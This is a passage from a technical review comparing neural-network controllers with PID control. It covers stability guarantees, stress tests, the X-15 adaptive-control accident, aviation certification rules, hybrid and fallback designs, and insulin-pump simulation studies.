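| Linear controller trained with the constraint | 3 dB, 20° | about 1,500 |

This is one of the cleaner comparisons between a network and a linear controller, because both had to meet the same robustness requirement. The network outperformed the linear controller by half, and an unconstrained network would have shown twice that advantage. However, the network was small, with 16 neurons and two memory states, and the proof used a rigid model with two states, whereas the simulated cart and rod had four. The proven 3 dB margin is also half of what engineers usually ask for.

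A third approach does not require analysing the network. In *Forward-Invariant Policy Classes for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Multicopter Control*, Tsai, Zahed and colleagues (2026) let a network select among 81 sets of feedback gains for a quadrotor, up to ten times a second. They found a single Lyapunov function of 14 error states that decreases under all 81 sets. The tracking error therefore stays within its limits whichever sets the network selects. This guarantee holds for a network of any size, even during random exploration in training. None of the 700 simulated flights left the proven region, although many started near its edge. The proof assumes an exact model, no delay and no actuator saturation, so it does not establish robustness when any of these assumptions fails.

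On real equipment, the stability certificate is sometimes learned. In *Contraction Metric Based Safe Reinforcement Learning Force Control for a Hydraulic Actuator*, Maitan, Toschi and colleagues (2026) trained an agent directly on a hydraulic test bench to adjust the gains of a PI controller. A filter corrected commands that threatened stability, using a condition under which neighbouring trajectories converge. A second network had learned this condition from simulated stable and unstable runs of an eight-state model. Force tracking was better than with a fixed-gain baseline, and the filter reduced chattering. The filter is useful protection during training, but it does not prove stability, because the learned condition is only approximate and the filter applies it only to the force error. The researchers say that robustness in extreme conditions remains a challenge.

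### Training and tuning for a family of plants

Domain randomisation, which randomly varies the simulated plant during training, makes a neural controller more robust but does not measure how robust it is. A network that relies on one exact delay scores badly when the delay changes between episodes, so training favours behaviour that is less sensitive to such changes.

PID gains can be tuned on randomised plants too. The optimiser scores each set of gains on 50 simulated plants drawn from the same distribution, rather than on one, and keeps the set with the best average or worst-case score. If the example plant's gain and delay can each rise by 30%, an optimiser that checks the worst case has to reject the Ziegler–Nichols gains, although they are close to the best for the nominal plant. An optimiser that averages over a few random plants might miss the case where both rise by 30%, and so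 might training a network on average reward.

As with practice tasks, designing only the network for varied plants makes a comparison uneven. The comparison can also favor the PID controller, because a cautious textbook tuning such as SIMC has generous stability margins, while a network trained on a single plant may have none.

The width of the randomisation is a design choice, and papers should report it. *Hovering Flight of Soft-Actuated Insect-Scale Micro Aerial Vehicles using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) varies this width. It tests each type of controller in 100 simulated five-second flights with different robot parameters, disturbances, delays and starting states. Five seconds is long enough to reveal fast instability in a tiny flying robot, but detecting a slowly growing oscillation or a drifting integral would require longer runs.

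### A fair stress test

Tsai and colleagues ran one of the better-designed stress tests. They froze all the controllers first, then flew each through the same 40 scenarios under several kinds of perturbation. The fixed-gain baseline, which feeds back the full state and is not a PID controller, used the middle set of the 81. A further network chose from a wider range of gains that lacked a common Lyapunov function. A run was safe if the quadrotor stayed within limits on tilt, height and distance, and on time if it reached the target by a deadline. The table gives the percentage of safe runs, then the percentage on time:

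| Condition | Fixed gains | Network, proven gain sets | Network, wider gain sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
| Wind of 2 m/s | 100 / 100 | 100 / 82 | 100 / 100 |
| Changed mass, inertia and actuators | 100 / 20 | 100 / 22.5 | 100 / 6.5 |
| Sensor noise | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
| 60 ms delay | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 2 / 81.5 |
| Joint condition, including wind, noise and delay | 100 / 10 | 100 / 12.5 | 0 / 0 |

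In nominal flight, the network with wider gains looked as good as the others, and its hovering error was 8% lower than with the fixed gains. Under a 60 ms delay, it broke a safety limit in 98% of runs, but a test that recorded only arrivals would have shown an 81.5% success rate.

The range of gains probably explains more of the difference than the proof, which does not cover delay. The proven sets make the loop respond at 0.8, 1 or 1.2 times a nominal speed, and the wider sets at 0.6, 1 or 1.6 times. Making such a loop 1.6 times as fast divides its delay margin by 1.6. The fixed controller was safe with a delay of 60 ms, and no controller was safe at 100 ms, so the fixed controller's margin is probably between the two. A loop 1.6 times as fast would then have a margin between roughly 38 and 63 ms. A run with fixed gains at the fastest setting would have tested this explanation.

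Testing only 40 scenarios also limits what can be concluded from the good results. Forty safe runs support only the conclusion that the failure rate is below about 7%, by the rule for clean test records.

A comparison between a network and a PID controller can use the same design with a few additions:

- Choose the perturbations from what the plant will meet in service, such as the oldest acceptable valve or the slowest approved sensor, and apply them where they occur physically.
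- Let both sides train or tune on the same family of plants, then freeze both.
- Draw the test conditions once and run both controllers on every draw, so that neither gets the easier plants.
- Include combinations, since the Ziegler–Nichols loop fails only when gain and delay rise together.
- Go beyond the training range, in steps, until each controller fails, and report where that happens.

The last step matters because a pass rate of 100% for both controllers doesn't show which has the larger margin before failure. If the quadrotor tests had stopped at 60 ms, readers would not know that the two safe controllers were within 40 ms of failing. Tests outside the training range also show how a controller fails. One may lose accuracy gradually, which gives an operator time to act, while another may work perfectly up to a limit and then lose control of the plant.

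Noise cannot destabilise a linear loop, but the controller multiplies it by its gain and passes it to the actuator. For fast noise, a PI controller with Kp = 9 moves the actuator nearly twice as much as one with Kp = 5. A neural network's gain is its local slope, which varies with the operating point. Tests should therefore report how much the actuator command varies under noise, as well as tracking error. This also bears on the microreactor tests in a later section.

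### What the X-15 and Rohrs' example taught adaptive control

Control engineers have seen controllers before that performed excellently under nominal conditions but were fragile. In the 1960s, adaptive controllers, which adjust their own gains during operation, caused much the same excitement as learned controllers do now. Vernade and colleagues recall that adaptive controllers appeared to behave "intelligently".

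The best-known case is the X-15, a rocket-powered research aircraft that flew at up to six times the speed of sound. Its response to the controls changed greatly between thin and dense air. One of the three aircraft carried an adaptive controller called the MH-96, which raised its gain until a small oscillation appeared, then lowered it just enough to keep the oscillation below a set size. By design, this kept the gain margin close to 1.

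NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) reports nearly constant response across the flight range and high reliability over 65 flights. The designers had not needed accurate knowledge of the aircraft's aerodynamics, an advantage also claimed for model-free reinforcement learning. According to Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, pilots generally rated the adaptive aircraft as high as or higher than the two X-15s with fixed gains. But NASA also found that the gain sometimes exceeded the critical value in flight, and that the aircraft's motions then diverged.

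On 15 November 1967, an electrical disturbance degraded the controls during the climb. The aircraft drifted off its heading and entered a spin at about Mach 5 after passing its peak altitude. The pilot, Michael Adams, recovered from the spin into an inverted dive. The MH-96 then began to oscillate, which prevented further recovery, and the aircraft broke up at about 65,000 feet, killing Adams. The 64 earlier flights with the system could have shown only that the failure rate was below about 5% per flight, even if conditions had never changed.

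Dydek and colleagues reproduced much of the sequence in simulation by assuming that one control surface lost 80% of its effectiveness. With the same fault, a modern adaptive controller, designed with a stability proof that accounts for actuator limits, completed the simulated flight. They conclude that all of the roughly 200 X-15 flights would have been safe with this controller, which goes too far because they simulated one assumed fault and could not reproduce every event. *The X-15 3-65 Accident* (Orr, Statler and Barshi, 2014) also traces the loss to electrical and instrument failures and to the design of the pilot's displays. The original controller's thin margin was one of several causes, and it mattered most once the others had moved the plant away from what the designers expected.

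By the 1980s, adaptive controllers had proofs of stability. In 1985 Charles Rohrs, Lena Valavani, Michael Athans and Gunter Stein showed that these proofs guaranteed little on a slightly different plant. The designer in their example believes that the plant is 2/(s+1), which is stable under proportional feedback of any strength. The real plant also has a fast component, 229/(s²+30s+229), which hardly affects its slow response. With that component, the loop becomes unstable at a feedback gain of about 17.

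The adaptive law changes the feedback gain at a rate proportional to the tracking error times the measured output. A small, persistent disturbance appears in both factors, so their product contains its square, which never averages to zero. The gain slowly rises while tracking looks fine, until it passes 17 and the loop becomes unstable. The proof was correct for the plant it assumed, which would remain stable however high the gain rose.

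*A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (Annaswamy and Fradkov, 2021) traces seven decades of work on stability and robustness in the field. To prevent drift in the adaptive gains, designers usually stop adaptation when the error is no larger than the noise, pull the gains gently back towards safe values, or set hard limits on them. Each of these methods gives up some nominal performance for more robustness margin.

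A network with frozen weights cannot drift in service as Rohrs' controller did, but training can still give it excessive gain. If the simulator leaves out the fast dynamics, the reward keeps rising with gain, as it did for the quadrotor network that learned to switch its motors faster than real ones can follow. An optimiser that tunes PID gains in the same simulator will also favour higher gains. Sarhadi's harder underwater-vehicle test included unmodelled fast dynamics based on Rohrs' example but with less damping. The plain PD controller became unstable in this test despite its good nominal response.

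## Interpretability, certification and keeping PID in the loop

Stability margins and stress tests describe how a controller behaves, but the people who approve one for an aircraft or a reactor also want to know why it behaves that way. The word "interpretable" covers three separate abilities, and a realistic PID installation does not offer all of them, although supporters of PID often say that it is interpretable and a neural network is not.

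### Reading, predicting and diagnosing

When a single PID loop controls a nearly linear plant, an engineer can read from the formula what each part does, predict by calculation how the loop will respond to an untested condition, and diagnose from the records which part caused a fault.

Installed controllers are rarely that simple. In a water tank, for example, a level controller might set a target inflow, and a flow controller might set the pump speed to deliver it. If engineers give each loop separate gains for three bands of water level, the two loops have 18 gains. An override controller that takes over the pump when the supply reservoir runs low adds three more. Filters, limits and band edges bring the total to perhaps 30 or 40 numbers.

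Reading this design takes an afternoon instead of a minute, but each number still has one function. The added complexity affects prediction more than readability. The usual margin calculation works inside one band while the override is inactive. Once the level crosses a band edge or the override takes over, engineers have to simulate the loop, as they would with a network. Switching quickly between two controllers can make the loop unstable even if each controller is stable on its own.

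The strongest argument for the interpretability of PID control is that it helps engineers diagnose faults. Suppose a tank runs low. If the log shows that the level controller raised the flow setpoint while the pump was already at full speed, the pump is probably worn or the pipe blocked. If the level controller lowered the setpoint, the level sensor probably read too high. Engineers can work this out because the signals between the controllers have names and units, and they know roughly what each value should have been.

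A network that maps level and flow straight to pump speed has no such signals. An engineer can still feed the recorded measurements back through it, reproduce every command exactly, and change one measurement at a time to see which ones affected the command. This does not show whether the command was wrong, because there is no requested flow to compare with the actual one.

### What certifiers ask of flight software

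Aviation has some of the most detailed rules for approving control software. Engineers first assess what would happen if a function failed. This assessment sets the function's design assurance level, from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it would not affect safety. The airborne software standard DO-178C requires evidence in proportion to the level, including traceability and structural coverage.

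Traceability means that engineers can trace each requirement to the code that implements it, and each piece of code to a requirement. For example, an autopilot might have to hold its altitude without pitching the aircraft more than 15°. The designers derive a requirement to limit the pitch command, and a programmer writes the line of code that limits it. A reviewer can then trace that line back to the 15° requirement.

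Structural coverage measures how much of the code the requirement-based tests execute. At level C, the tests must execute every statement. Level B also requires them to exercise both outcomes of every decision, and level A adds evidence that each condition within a decision can change that decision's outcome. If no test runs the anti-windup line of a PID controller, then a test is missing, a requirement is missing, or the line should not be there.

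Code coverage reveals almost nothing about a neural network, because every input passes through the same multiplications and additions. A single test case can therefore achieve 100% coverage, as Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*.

Measuring branch coverage as well as line coverage hardly helps. The network with a gain spike, described in the discussion of coverage, has three neurons that switch on at errors of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6. All three are off in a test at an error of 0 and on in a test at an error of 1, and in both tests the network gives the same command as the plain proportional controller. The two tests therefore pass and cover every line and branch without revealing the instability between 0.4 and 0.6.

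Neural controllers also lack traceability, as the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) explains in its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*. In conventional design, engineers derive each lower-level requirement from the one above it and can justify the step. In a trained network, the lowest level is thousands of weights, and nobody can trace an individual weight to a requirement. The FAA adds that engineers may be unable to identify how the network could misbehave, which undermines the standard analysis of failure modes. It suggests extensive stress testing instead.

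The FAA expects its existing regulations to be adequate for neural networks with fixed weights. These regulations require a system to perform its intended function and keep the effects of failures acceptable. However, the guidance on how to show compliance for software and complex hardware is inadequate for these networks.

Traceability and coverage have limits for PID as well. A controller with badly chosen gains can pass every coverage test, because coverage measures how much of the code the tests run, not how well the control loop performs. Engineers must justify the gains separately by calculating stability margins and comparing them with a requirement. PID's main advantage in certification is that engineers can do this calculation and regulators have accepted it for decades.

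### Guidance for machine learning at the end of 2026

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is writing general guidance before it approves many applications. In March 2024 it issued guidance on systems that assist or cooperate with people, and on 10 November 2025 it proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, according to its paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities (EASA, 2026). AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026. On 3 June 2026 the agency published a draft third issue of its guidance. According to EASA's announcement (2026), the draft extends the guidance to reinforcement learning and to advanced automation, in which a person may be absent during the operation. Comments closed on 12 August.

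EASA's approach centres on "learning assurance", which covers the data and the training process as well as the finished software. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, applicants must show that their data represent the intended operating conditions, quantify how well the model generalises, and demonstrate that it tolerates noise and unusual situations. For a controller trained in simulation, the simulator produces the data, so the simulator's accuracy would presumably become part of the evidence.

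EASA also asks for explainability, but not necessarily for a control law that people can read. Engineers and auditors need enough information to justify the model's behaviour, pilots need enough to use its output, and recorded data must support accident investigations. Where the model cannot be fully understood, EASA expects additional safety measures.

The FAA is using individual projects to develop general rules. For its first approvals, it favours networks that do not change in service, in functions where a failure would do little harm. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe an early case from Collins Aerospace, a small network that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. It is a level D function, and the pilot decides whether to follow the advice. The FAA and Collins agreed on what evidence would show compliance, and the FAA approved a document recording the agreement. This function is far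 less critical than moving an airliner's control surfaces. Neural controllers may be easier to certify on small drones, where the FAA says level D may be appropriate even for systems whose failure could cause loss of control.

SAE International and EUROCAE have been developing a joint standard since 2019. Their *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a set of slides presented to the FAA, limits the first issue to networks trained by supervised learning, with fixed weights, in functions up to level C. The slides defer reinforcement learning to the second issue. They gave June 2026 as the target for publication, after a first ballot drew about 1,800 comments. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page lists the standard as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. It also lists a report on what reinforcement learning would require, due on 30 June 2027.

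A primary flight controller trained by reinforcement learning therefore falls outside the first issue, both because of its training method and because its failure could be catastrophic. A network trained to imitate an existing controller would meet the training condition, but the first issue would cover it only for functions at level C or below. Even if a paper correctly reports that a learned flight controller outperforms PID, that controller may be impossible to get approved for an airliner today.

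### Replacing the network with a tree or a formula

Designers can try to keep what a network has learned without installing the network. In distillation, they train a simpler controller to reproduce its commands. A decision tree is a common choice. It asks a series of questions such as "is the error above 0.3?", and each path through the questions ends in a leaf that holds a command. The procedure is:

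1. Run the network on the simulated plant and record the measurements and commands.
2. Fit a tree to the recordings.
3. Run the tree on the plant and record the states it reaches, which will differ from the network's because the copy is imperfect.
4. Calculate what the network would have commanded in those states, add the results to the data and fit the tree again.

Designers repeat the last two steps until the tree's performance on the plant stops improving. To get a formula instead of a tree, they use a program that searches combinations of simple terms and keeps the most accurate formula of each length.

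A decision tree with a fixed command in each leaf copies smooth control badly. To stay within 0.1 of the proportional controller u = 5e for errors between −1 and 1, the tree needs 50 leaves, and a second input with as much influence on the command raises that to about 10,000. For five out of six constant loads on the plant used in the tuning examples, no leaf has a command that balances the load, so the actuator keeps jumping between two neighbouring commands. It jumps about every two seconds when the load is midway between them. The output moves by only ±0.01, so the tracking error hardly changes.

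Putting a linear formula in each leaf solves this, and one leaf is then enough for the proportional controller. But a tree with a linear formula in each leaf is a gain schedule. If distillation ends there, the comparison should include a schedule that an optimiser tuned directly, since direct tuning might find the same schedule with less effort. On the Industrial Benchmark, Gu and colleagues matched their best agent without a schedule, using two constants and a retuned PID controller.

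Distilling the network into a decision tree makes the control law readable if the tree is small. It also makes structural coverage informative again, because tests have to reach every leaf. It does not restore traceability, because the only explanation for a threshold of, say, 0.37 is that the network behaved that way. Any performance claim also has to come from tests of the tree, because the tree would go into service.

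### Networks that set the PID gains

Another option is to leave the PID law in place and let a network adjust its gains. Günther, Reichensdörfer and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretable PID Parameter Tuning for Control Engineering using General Dynamic Neural Networks*, used a network of nine neurons. Every 0.01 seconds, it took the plant's output and the error as inputs and produced three gains, which an ordinary PID controller used to compute the command. Training adjusted the network's weights to reduce the squared error. For each plant, the researchers tried ten random arrangements of connections and kept the best.

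They tested four simulated plants, with and without sensor noise and a disturbance, and ran each of the 16 combinations 50 times. The network-tuned controller beat a PID controller with fixed gains in 15 of them and a model-based controller in 13. The table gives the root-mean-square errors without noise, first without the disturbance and then with it:

| Plant | Gains set by network | Fixed PID | Model-based controller |
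|---|---|---|---|
| Two connected tanks | 0.74 / 0.84 | 0.95 / 1.00 | 1.10 / 1.20 |
| Pendulum balanced on a cart | 0.034 / 0.09 | 0.035 / 140 | 0.05 / 140 |
| Plant with a long delay | 0.13 / 0.26 | 0.22 / 0.36 | 0.18 / 0.19 |
| Chaotic convection loop | 0.23 / 1.9 | 0.24 / 13 | 0.26 / 9.8 |

The 15 wins are less impressive than they sound. On the pendulum and the convection loop, the network-tuned controller was only 3% to 4% ahead before the disturbance. Günther and colleagues chose the size of the disturbance by increasing it until only one controller still coped. The result shows that the network-tuned controller tolerated the largest disturbance, but the ratio of 140 to 0.09 only reflects the pendulum falling over.

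In the tests without a disturbance, the fixed PID controller performed clearly worse on the tanks and on the plant with a delay. Its derivative gain was negative on both plants, which normally reduces damping, so better tuning might have narrowed the gap. The pendulum's PID gains came from an earlier publication.

The paper's title promises interpretability, and the design provides some. The three gains are visible at every moment, so an engineer reviewing an incident can see that the controller raised Kp when the flow was far from its target. Günther and colleagues also tested, at each time step, whether the loop would be stable if the current gains stayed fixed. The convection loop failed this test at the start, while it was settling, and after the disturbance. They explain that the test assumes the plant is near its steady state, which was not true at those times. The test therefore provides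 no assurance when an operator would most want it. Even passing at every step would not prove stability, because rapid changes between sets of gains that are each stable when fixed can destabilise a loop.

Designers often limit each gain to a fixed range. Garcés, Rojas and colleagues (2026) did this in *Model-Free Reinforcement Learning Control for Resilient Cyber-Physical Systems*, using agents that adjust the gains at every step. They simulated a simple plant whose measurements arrived late, noisy or frozen, as they might during a cyberattack. The learned tuners for PID and for MPC had the lowest mean errors and the least variation among the controllers compared. The paper does not describe how its ordinary PID benchmark was tuned, so the size of the improvement is hard to judge. The paper presents the ranges as a way to preserve safety but leaves proofs of stability to future work.

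Separate limits on each gain can admit bad combinations. Suppose the limits for the tuning example allow everything from the cautious SIMC gains (Kp = 2.5, Ki = 0.25) to the Ziegler–Nichols gains (Kp = 9, Ki = 2.7). The loop tolerates 5.3 seconds of extra delay with the cautious SIMC gains and 0.46 seconds with the Ziegler–Nichols gains. But the same limits allow Kp = 2.5 with Ki = 2.7, which tolerates only 0.19 seconds. Engineers have to check both every combination the network could select and the switching between them, as Tsai and colleagues did with one Lyapunov function for all 81 of their gain sets.

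The simplest way to avoid these problems is to stop learning before the controller enters service. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Shallow Controllers*, Lawrence, Forbes and colleagues (2021) treated a PID controller as the policy to train, with the three gains and an anti-windup coefficient as its four adjustable parameters. They trained it entirely on a real two-tank rig at Honeywell. The controller ran the level loop while a computer recorded the data. A critic network learned from the data which changes in command would reduce the error, and the program updated the controller's gains accordingly. When training ended, only an ordinary PID controller remained.

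| Tuning method | Absolute error | Settling time (s) | Peak sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning, mean of three runs | 39.3 | 127 | 1.32 |
| SIMC | 47.7 | 215 | 1.25 |
| Accutune III, Honeywell's automatic tuner | 54.1 | 160 | 1.41 |

The learned gains cut the absolute error by 18% relative to SIMC, with slightly less robustness. Part of the difference may come from the SIMC setting, since the table uses a closed-loop time constant of 20 seconds instead of the rule's default of 9.2. SIMC and Accutune also do not optimize the agent's training objective, and Lawrence and colleagues include them only as examples of reasonable performance. Training took 30 to 50 minutes, compared with about 10 for Accutune. Installing the learned gains requires very little new evidence, because a reviewer can assess them without knowing how they were found.

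### Networks that add to the PID command

A network can also add its own signal to the PID controller's output without changing the gains. Rigby, Wagner and colleagues (2026) did this for a simulated nuclear plant in *A Reinforcement Learning Approach to Augment Conventional PID Control*. They aimed to keep the steam generator's outlet temperature steady while the plant changed its power by 9% to 15% per minute. The PID controller ran as usual, and an agent trained by reinforcement learning supplied a feedforward signal, taking about a millisecond per decision. The best agents used the PPO algorithm and a dead zone that set small corrections to zero.

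Rigby and colleagues then made the network's signal fail in two ways. Control remained strong when the signal disappeared, but was worse when it stuck at a fixed value. In both cases the PID controller kept the plant stable and eventually brought it back to a steady state.

The tuning example suggests why a stuck feedforward signal is harder to handle than a missing one. A missing or wrong signal acts as a load disturbance on the PID loop, and with the default SIMC tuning, the accumulated error is 1.6 for each unit of load. Suppose the signal should be −1 during a power reduction. If it disappears, the PID controller has to make up one unit. If it has stuck at +1 since the last power increase, the controller has to make up two, and the accumulated error doubles to 3.2. The stuck signal also uses up actuator travel. Designers can reduce both effects by capping the network's signal, for example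 at a fifth of the actuator's range, so that the PID controller can always cancel it.

A signal that keeps changing in the wrong way is more dangerous than one that is lost or stuck. True feedforward depends only on the setpoint or a measured disturbance, so it cannot destabilise the loop. But Rigby and colleagues report how their agents responded to temperature deviations, which suggests the agents used the controlled temperature as an input. If so, the network forms a second feedback loop, and the PID controller's stability margins no longer describe the whole system. Tests with a lost or stuck signal cut this second loop, so they cannot reveal any instability it causes.

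### A monitor that hands control back to PID

The network can also have full control until a monitor detects an unsafe situation and switches to a PID controller that engineers have already analysed. Lawrence and colleagues used a simple version of this on their rig. When tracking with the newly learned gains became too poor, the software returned to gains known to keep the tanks stable, and the next trial started from a steady state. This let training continue without supervision.

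The monitor has to switch early enough for the PID controller to recover. Suppose the output in the tuning example must stay below 2, and the network has pushed the actuator to its maximum of 5. Because of the plant's one-second delay, the output keeps rising for a second after the switch, whatever the PID controller commands. Switching when the output is 1.9 would let it reach 2.2. To keep it below 2, the monitor has to switch by the time the output reaches 1.68, and the PID controller has to cut the actuator to zero immediately.

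The PID controller may not take over safely if its integral has been growing while the network was controlling the system. The idle PID controller therefore has to adjust its integral continuously so that its output matches the network's commands, as industrial controllers do in manual mode. Otherwise, the handover itself can cause the violation the monitor was meant to prevent. The monitor must also avoid switching back and forth, and it needs sensors that do not fail together with the network's.

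This arrangement moves much of the safety argument from the network to two simpler components that engineers can trace and test in the usual way. But according to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA does not accept a lower assurance level for a learned component merely because it is part of a larger system. Applicants would presumably have to show that the monitor catches the network's failures in time, including when the PID controller has little room to recover.

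### Fair baselines for a hybrid

A hybrid contains its own baseline, which makes one comparison very easy: turn the network off and measure again. On its own this can mislead, because designers may have chosen gentle PID gains on the assumption that the network would do most of the work. Three comparisons together give a clearer answer:

- **The same PID controller without the network** shows how much the loop depends on the network.
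- **A PID controller retuned for the hybrid's objective** shows whether the network was necessary. It should have an ordinary gain schedule or feedforward term if the network's inputs would allow one.
- **The hybrid with its network failed** shows what the plant's owner has on a bad day. The faults should include a lost signal, a signal stuck at its most harmful permitted value, and a signal that keeps changing wrongly.

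Retuning can change the conclusion. When Félix-Arredondo and colleagues retrained the PID part of their hybrid alone, they recovered most of the improvement on one family of plants. Günther and colleagues retuned the fixed gains to minimize error on at least the convection loop, but did not test a failed network. Garcés and colleagues tested a sensor fault by freezing the measurements that reached the controller, which left the network itself intact.

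The comparisons can also favor different gains, because the PID gains that work best alongside a network that is working properly may be too weak for the PID controller to recover the plant alone. Designers can keep a second set of gains for the fallback, but then they also have to test the switch between the two sets.

### What the evidence costs in performance

Stronger evidence of safety came with worse performance in three of the studies described earlier. The proven stability margin removed about half of the lead that the network of Junnarkar and colleagues had over a linear controller with the same margin. The MPC fallback removed more than half of the speed advantage of the networks of Beja-Battais and colleagues. The networks in both studies still kept a clear advantage. In wind, however, the network that Tsai and colleagues restricted to proven gain sets arrived on time less often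 than the fixed-gain baseline.

Whether the loss of performance is acceptable depends on how much the network outperforms a retuned PID controller. If the advantage is only 3%, little of it would remain after such a loss, and the plant's owner would do better to tune the PID controller and keep the established evidence. A network that halves the time a patient spends with dangerously low glucose could lose half of that benefit to a monitor or a proven margin and still be clearly better. Lawrence and colleagues improved on SIMC by 18% without giving up any of the evidence that supports PID, but they did not test an unrestricted network on the rig, so nobody knows how much performance they lost by keeping the PID structure.

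## Comparisons with the controller already in service

The operator of a working plant wants to know whether a neural controller would improve on the existing one. Researchers have studied this question for insulin pumps, nuclear microreactors and gravitational-wave detectors. Many insulin pumps on sale use PID. Rigby and colleagues note that nuclear control systems are typically classical and often based on PID. The microreactor discussed below, however, is still only a design. The detectors use hand-designed linear controllers, which are more elaborate than PID but built on the same theory.

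### Insulin pumps

People with type 1 diabetes cannot make insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose. In an automated system, a control algorithm links a glucose sensor to an insulin pump. The pump delivers a slow background flow (basal insulin) and a larger dose at meals (a bolus). In the hybrid systems now on sale, the algorithm adjusts the background flow, and the wearer announces each meal because injected insulin acts too slowly for feedback alone to control the rise in glucose after eating.

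Fox, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control*, call PID the most common basis for commercial systems. Emerson, Guy and McConville (2022), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Safer Blood Glucose Control*, write that most hybrid systems use PID or MPC, and name Medtronic's 670G and 780G as PID systems. Plain PID can deliver too much insulin, so the version in these pumps also accounts for insulin still active in the body.

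Both teams used the UVA/Padova simulator, which the US Food and Drug Administration accepts as a substitute for animal trials. It uses 13 state variables to model how glucose and insulin move through the body, and includes ten virtual children, ten adolescents and ten adults. It leaves out exercise, stress and illness, and its virtual patients don't eat something sweet when their glucose is low.

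#### Gains searched for each patient

Fox and colleagues trained a separate network for each virtual patient, using a reward based on a standard risk score. The score treats a glucose of 70 mg/dL as being as bad as one of 280, because low glucose can quickly lead to coma or death. They tuned the PID controller for each patient too, with several rounds of grid search on the same score. They also ran both controllers with meal announcements, which triggered a bolus calculated by a standard formula. The table gives medians over 9,000 ten-day runs per method:

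| Controller | Told about meals | Risk score | Time at 70–180 mg/dL | Time below 70 | Time above 180 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PID | no | 8.86 | 71.7% | 2.0% | 24.7% |
| RL | no | 6.50 | 72.7% | 0.7% | 26.2% |
| Fixed dosing formula | yes | 8.34 | 71.1% | 2.6% | 23.9% |
| PID | yes | 8.31 | 76.5% | 3.2% | 18.7% |
| RL | yes | 4.24 | 77.1% | 0.0% | 22.4% |

The abstract reports that RL reduced risk by nearly 50% compared with the dosing formula, from 8.34 to 4.24. Compared with PID, RL reduced risk by almost as much when both controllers received meal information, but by only 27% when neither did.

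Time in range hardly changed. With announcements, RL increased it by about eight minutes a day. RL also cut time below 70 by about 46 minutes a day and increased time above 180 by about 52 minutes. This is a good trade because low glucose is the more immediate danger, and the risk score favors it.

The network received the last four hours of glucose readings and insulin doses, so it could give less insulin when earlier doses were still working. The PID controller received only glucose readings and, unlike the pumps it represented, did not correct for active insulin. This omission may explain some of the lows that occurred under PID but not under RL.

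The published gains also raise doubts about the search. The derivative gain has a magnitude of exactly 0.01 for 12 of the 30 patients and is not larger for any patient, which suggests that the search stopped at a limit and that stronger derivative action might have scored better. The printed formula also can't be quite what Fox and colleagues ran. All the listed gains are negative, so with the formula's signs the controller would deliver insulin only after glucose had averaged below the target. Readers can check both points in the public code.

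Fox and colleagues make a better case for learning with two further results. Without meal announcements, the network's insulin delivery peaked about 30 minutes after a meal, compared with 60 for PID, so the network seems to have learned to recognise a meal from the first readings. When one virtual adult ate identical meals at nearly fixed times rather than widely varying times, the risk fell by 24% under RL and by 12% under PID, whose fixed law cannot learn a routine. An MPC with a meal detector might do as well as the network, but the study did not include one.

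Neither controller was safe enough to use unsupervised. Fox and colleagues counted a run as a catastrophic failure if glucose fell below 5 mg/dL. PID failed in about 11 runs (0.12%) and RL in about 6 (0.07%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. A version of the network that needed less training, because it was fine-tuned from another patient's, failed in 20 runs. It had no failures on the first five test seeds, even though they covered more than 12 years of simulated life.

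With one virtual adolescent, the RL controller exploited its reward. The designers had added a large penalty for glucose above 1,000 mg/dL, but this patient never reached that level within ten days, even without insulin. The network learned to give no insulin, and the patient spent 97% of the time above 180 mg/dL.

#### Learning from a PID controller's records

Training each network from scratch took 16.5 years of simulated data per patient, and it would be unsafe to let an untrained controller experiment on a real patient. Emerson and colleagues therefore used offline RL, which learns from existing records instead of experimenting on the patient. For each virtual patient, they recorded 208 days under a PID controller with some random variation in the doses, then trained several networks on the recordings. The best all-round method, TD3-BC, rewards the network both for good outcomes and for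 staying close to the recorded doses.

The PID baseline was tuned for each patient by grid search, using the same reward as the learned controller, TD3-BC. Both controllers set only the background insulin flow, and a calculator delivered the same meal boluses for both. TD3-BC kept glucose in range 65.3% of the time, compared with 61.6% for PID, a gain of about 53 minutes a day. Glucose was below 70 mg/dL 0.2% of the time with TD3-BC and 0.4% with PID.

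Unlike the PID controller, the network received estimates of active insulin and of carbohydrate still being digested. Emerson and colleagues say that the carbohydrate information may explain part of the gain. They reasonably count the ease of adding such inputs as an advantage of RL, but a feedforward term could have given PID the same information. Training TD3-BC without the carbohydrate input would have shown how much that input contributed.

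Another of their experiments is relevant to pumps in daily use, whose settings go out of date as the wearer's needs change. They trained the network on records from the 20th-best set of PID gains instead of the best. It still beat that PID controller by 3.9 percentage points of time in range, but scored 13.2 points lower than when it was trained on records from the best gains. PID must therefore have lost at least 13 points between the best gains and the 20th-best. Retuning a badly set pump would improve time in range by more than three times as much as the network improved on a well-tuned one.

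Emerson and colleagues also tested a close variant of the controller from Fox and colleagues. It kept glucose in range only 34.9% of the time and failed in 13.3% of runs. They attribute the difference from Fox and colleagues' results to how each team chose its network. Fox and colleagues picked the network that did best on validation data, and reported that almost half of runs failed if they used the last network instead. Emerson and colleagues used the last network because, they argued, a pump that keeps learning in service has no validation stage. Whether this RL method beats PID or endangers the patient therefore depends on how researchers select the network.

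#### A weak PID baseline in 2025

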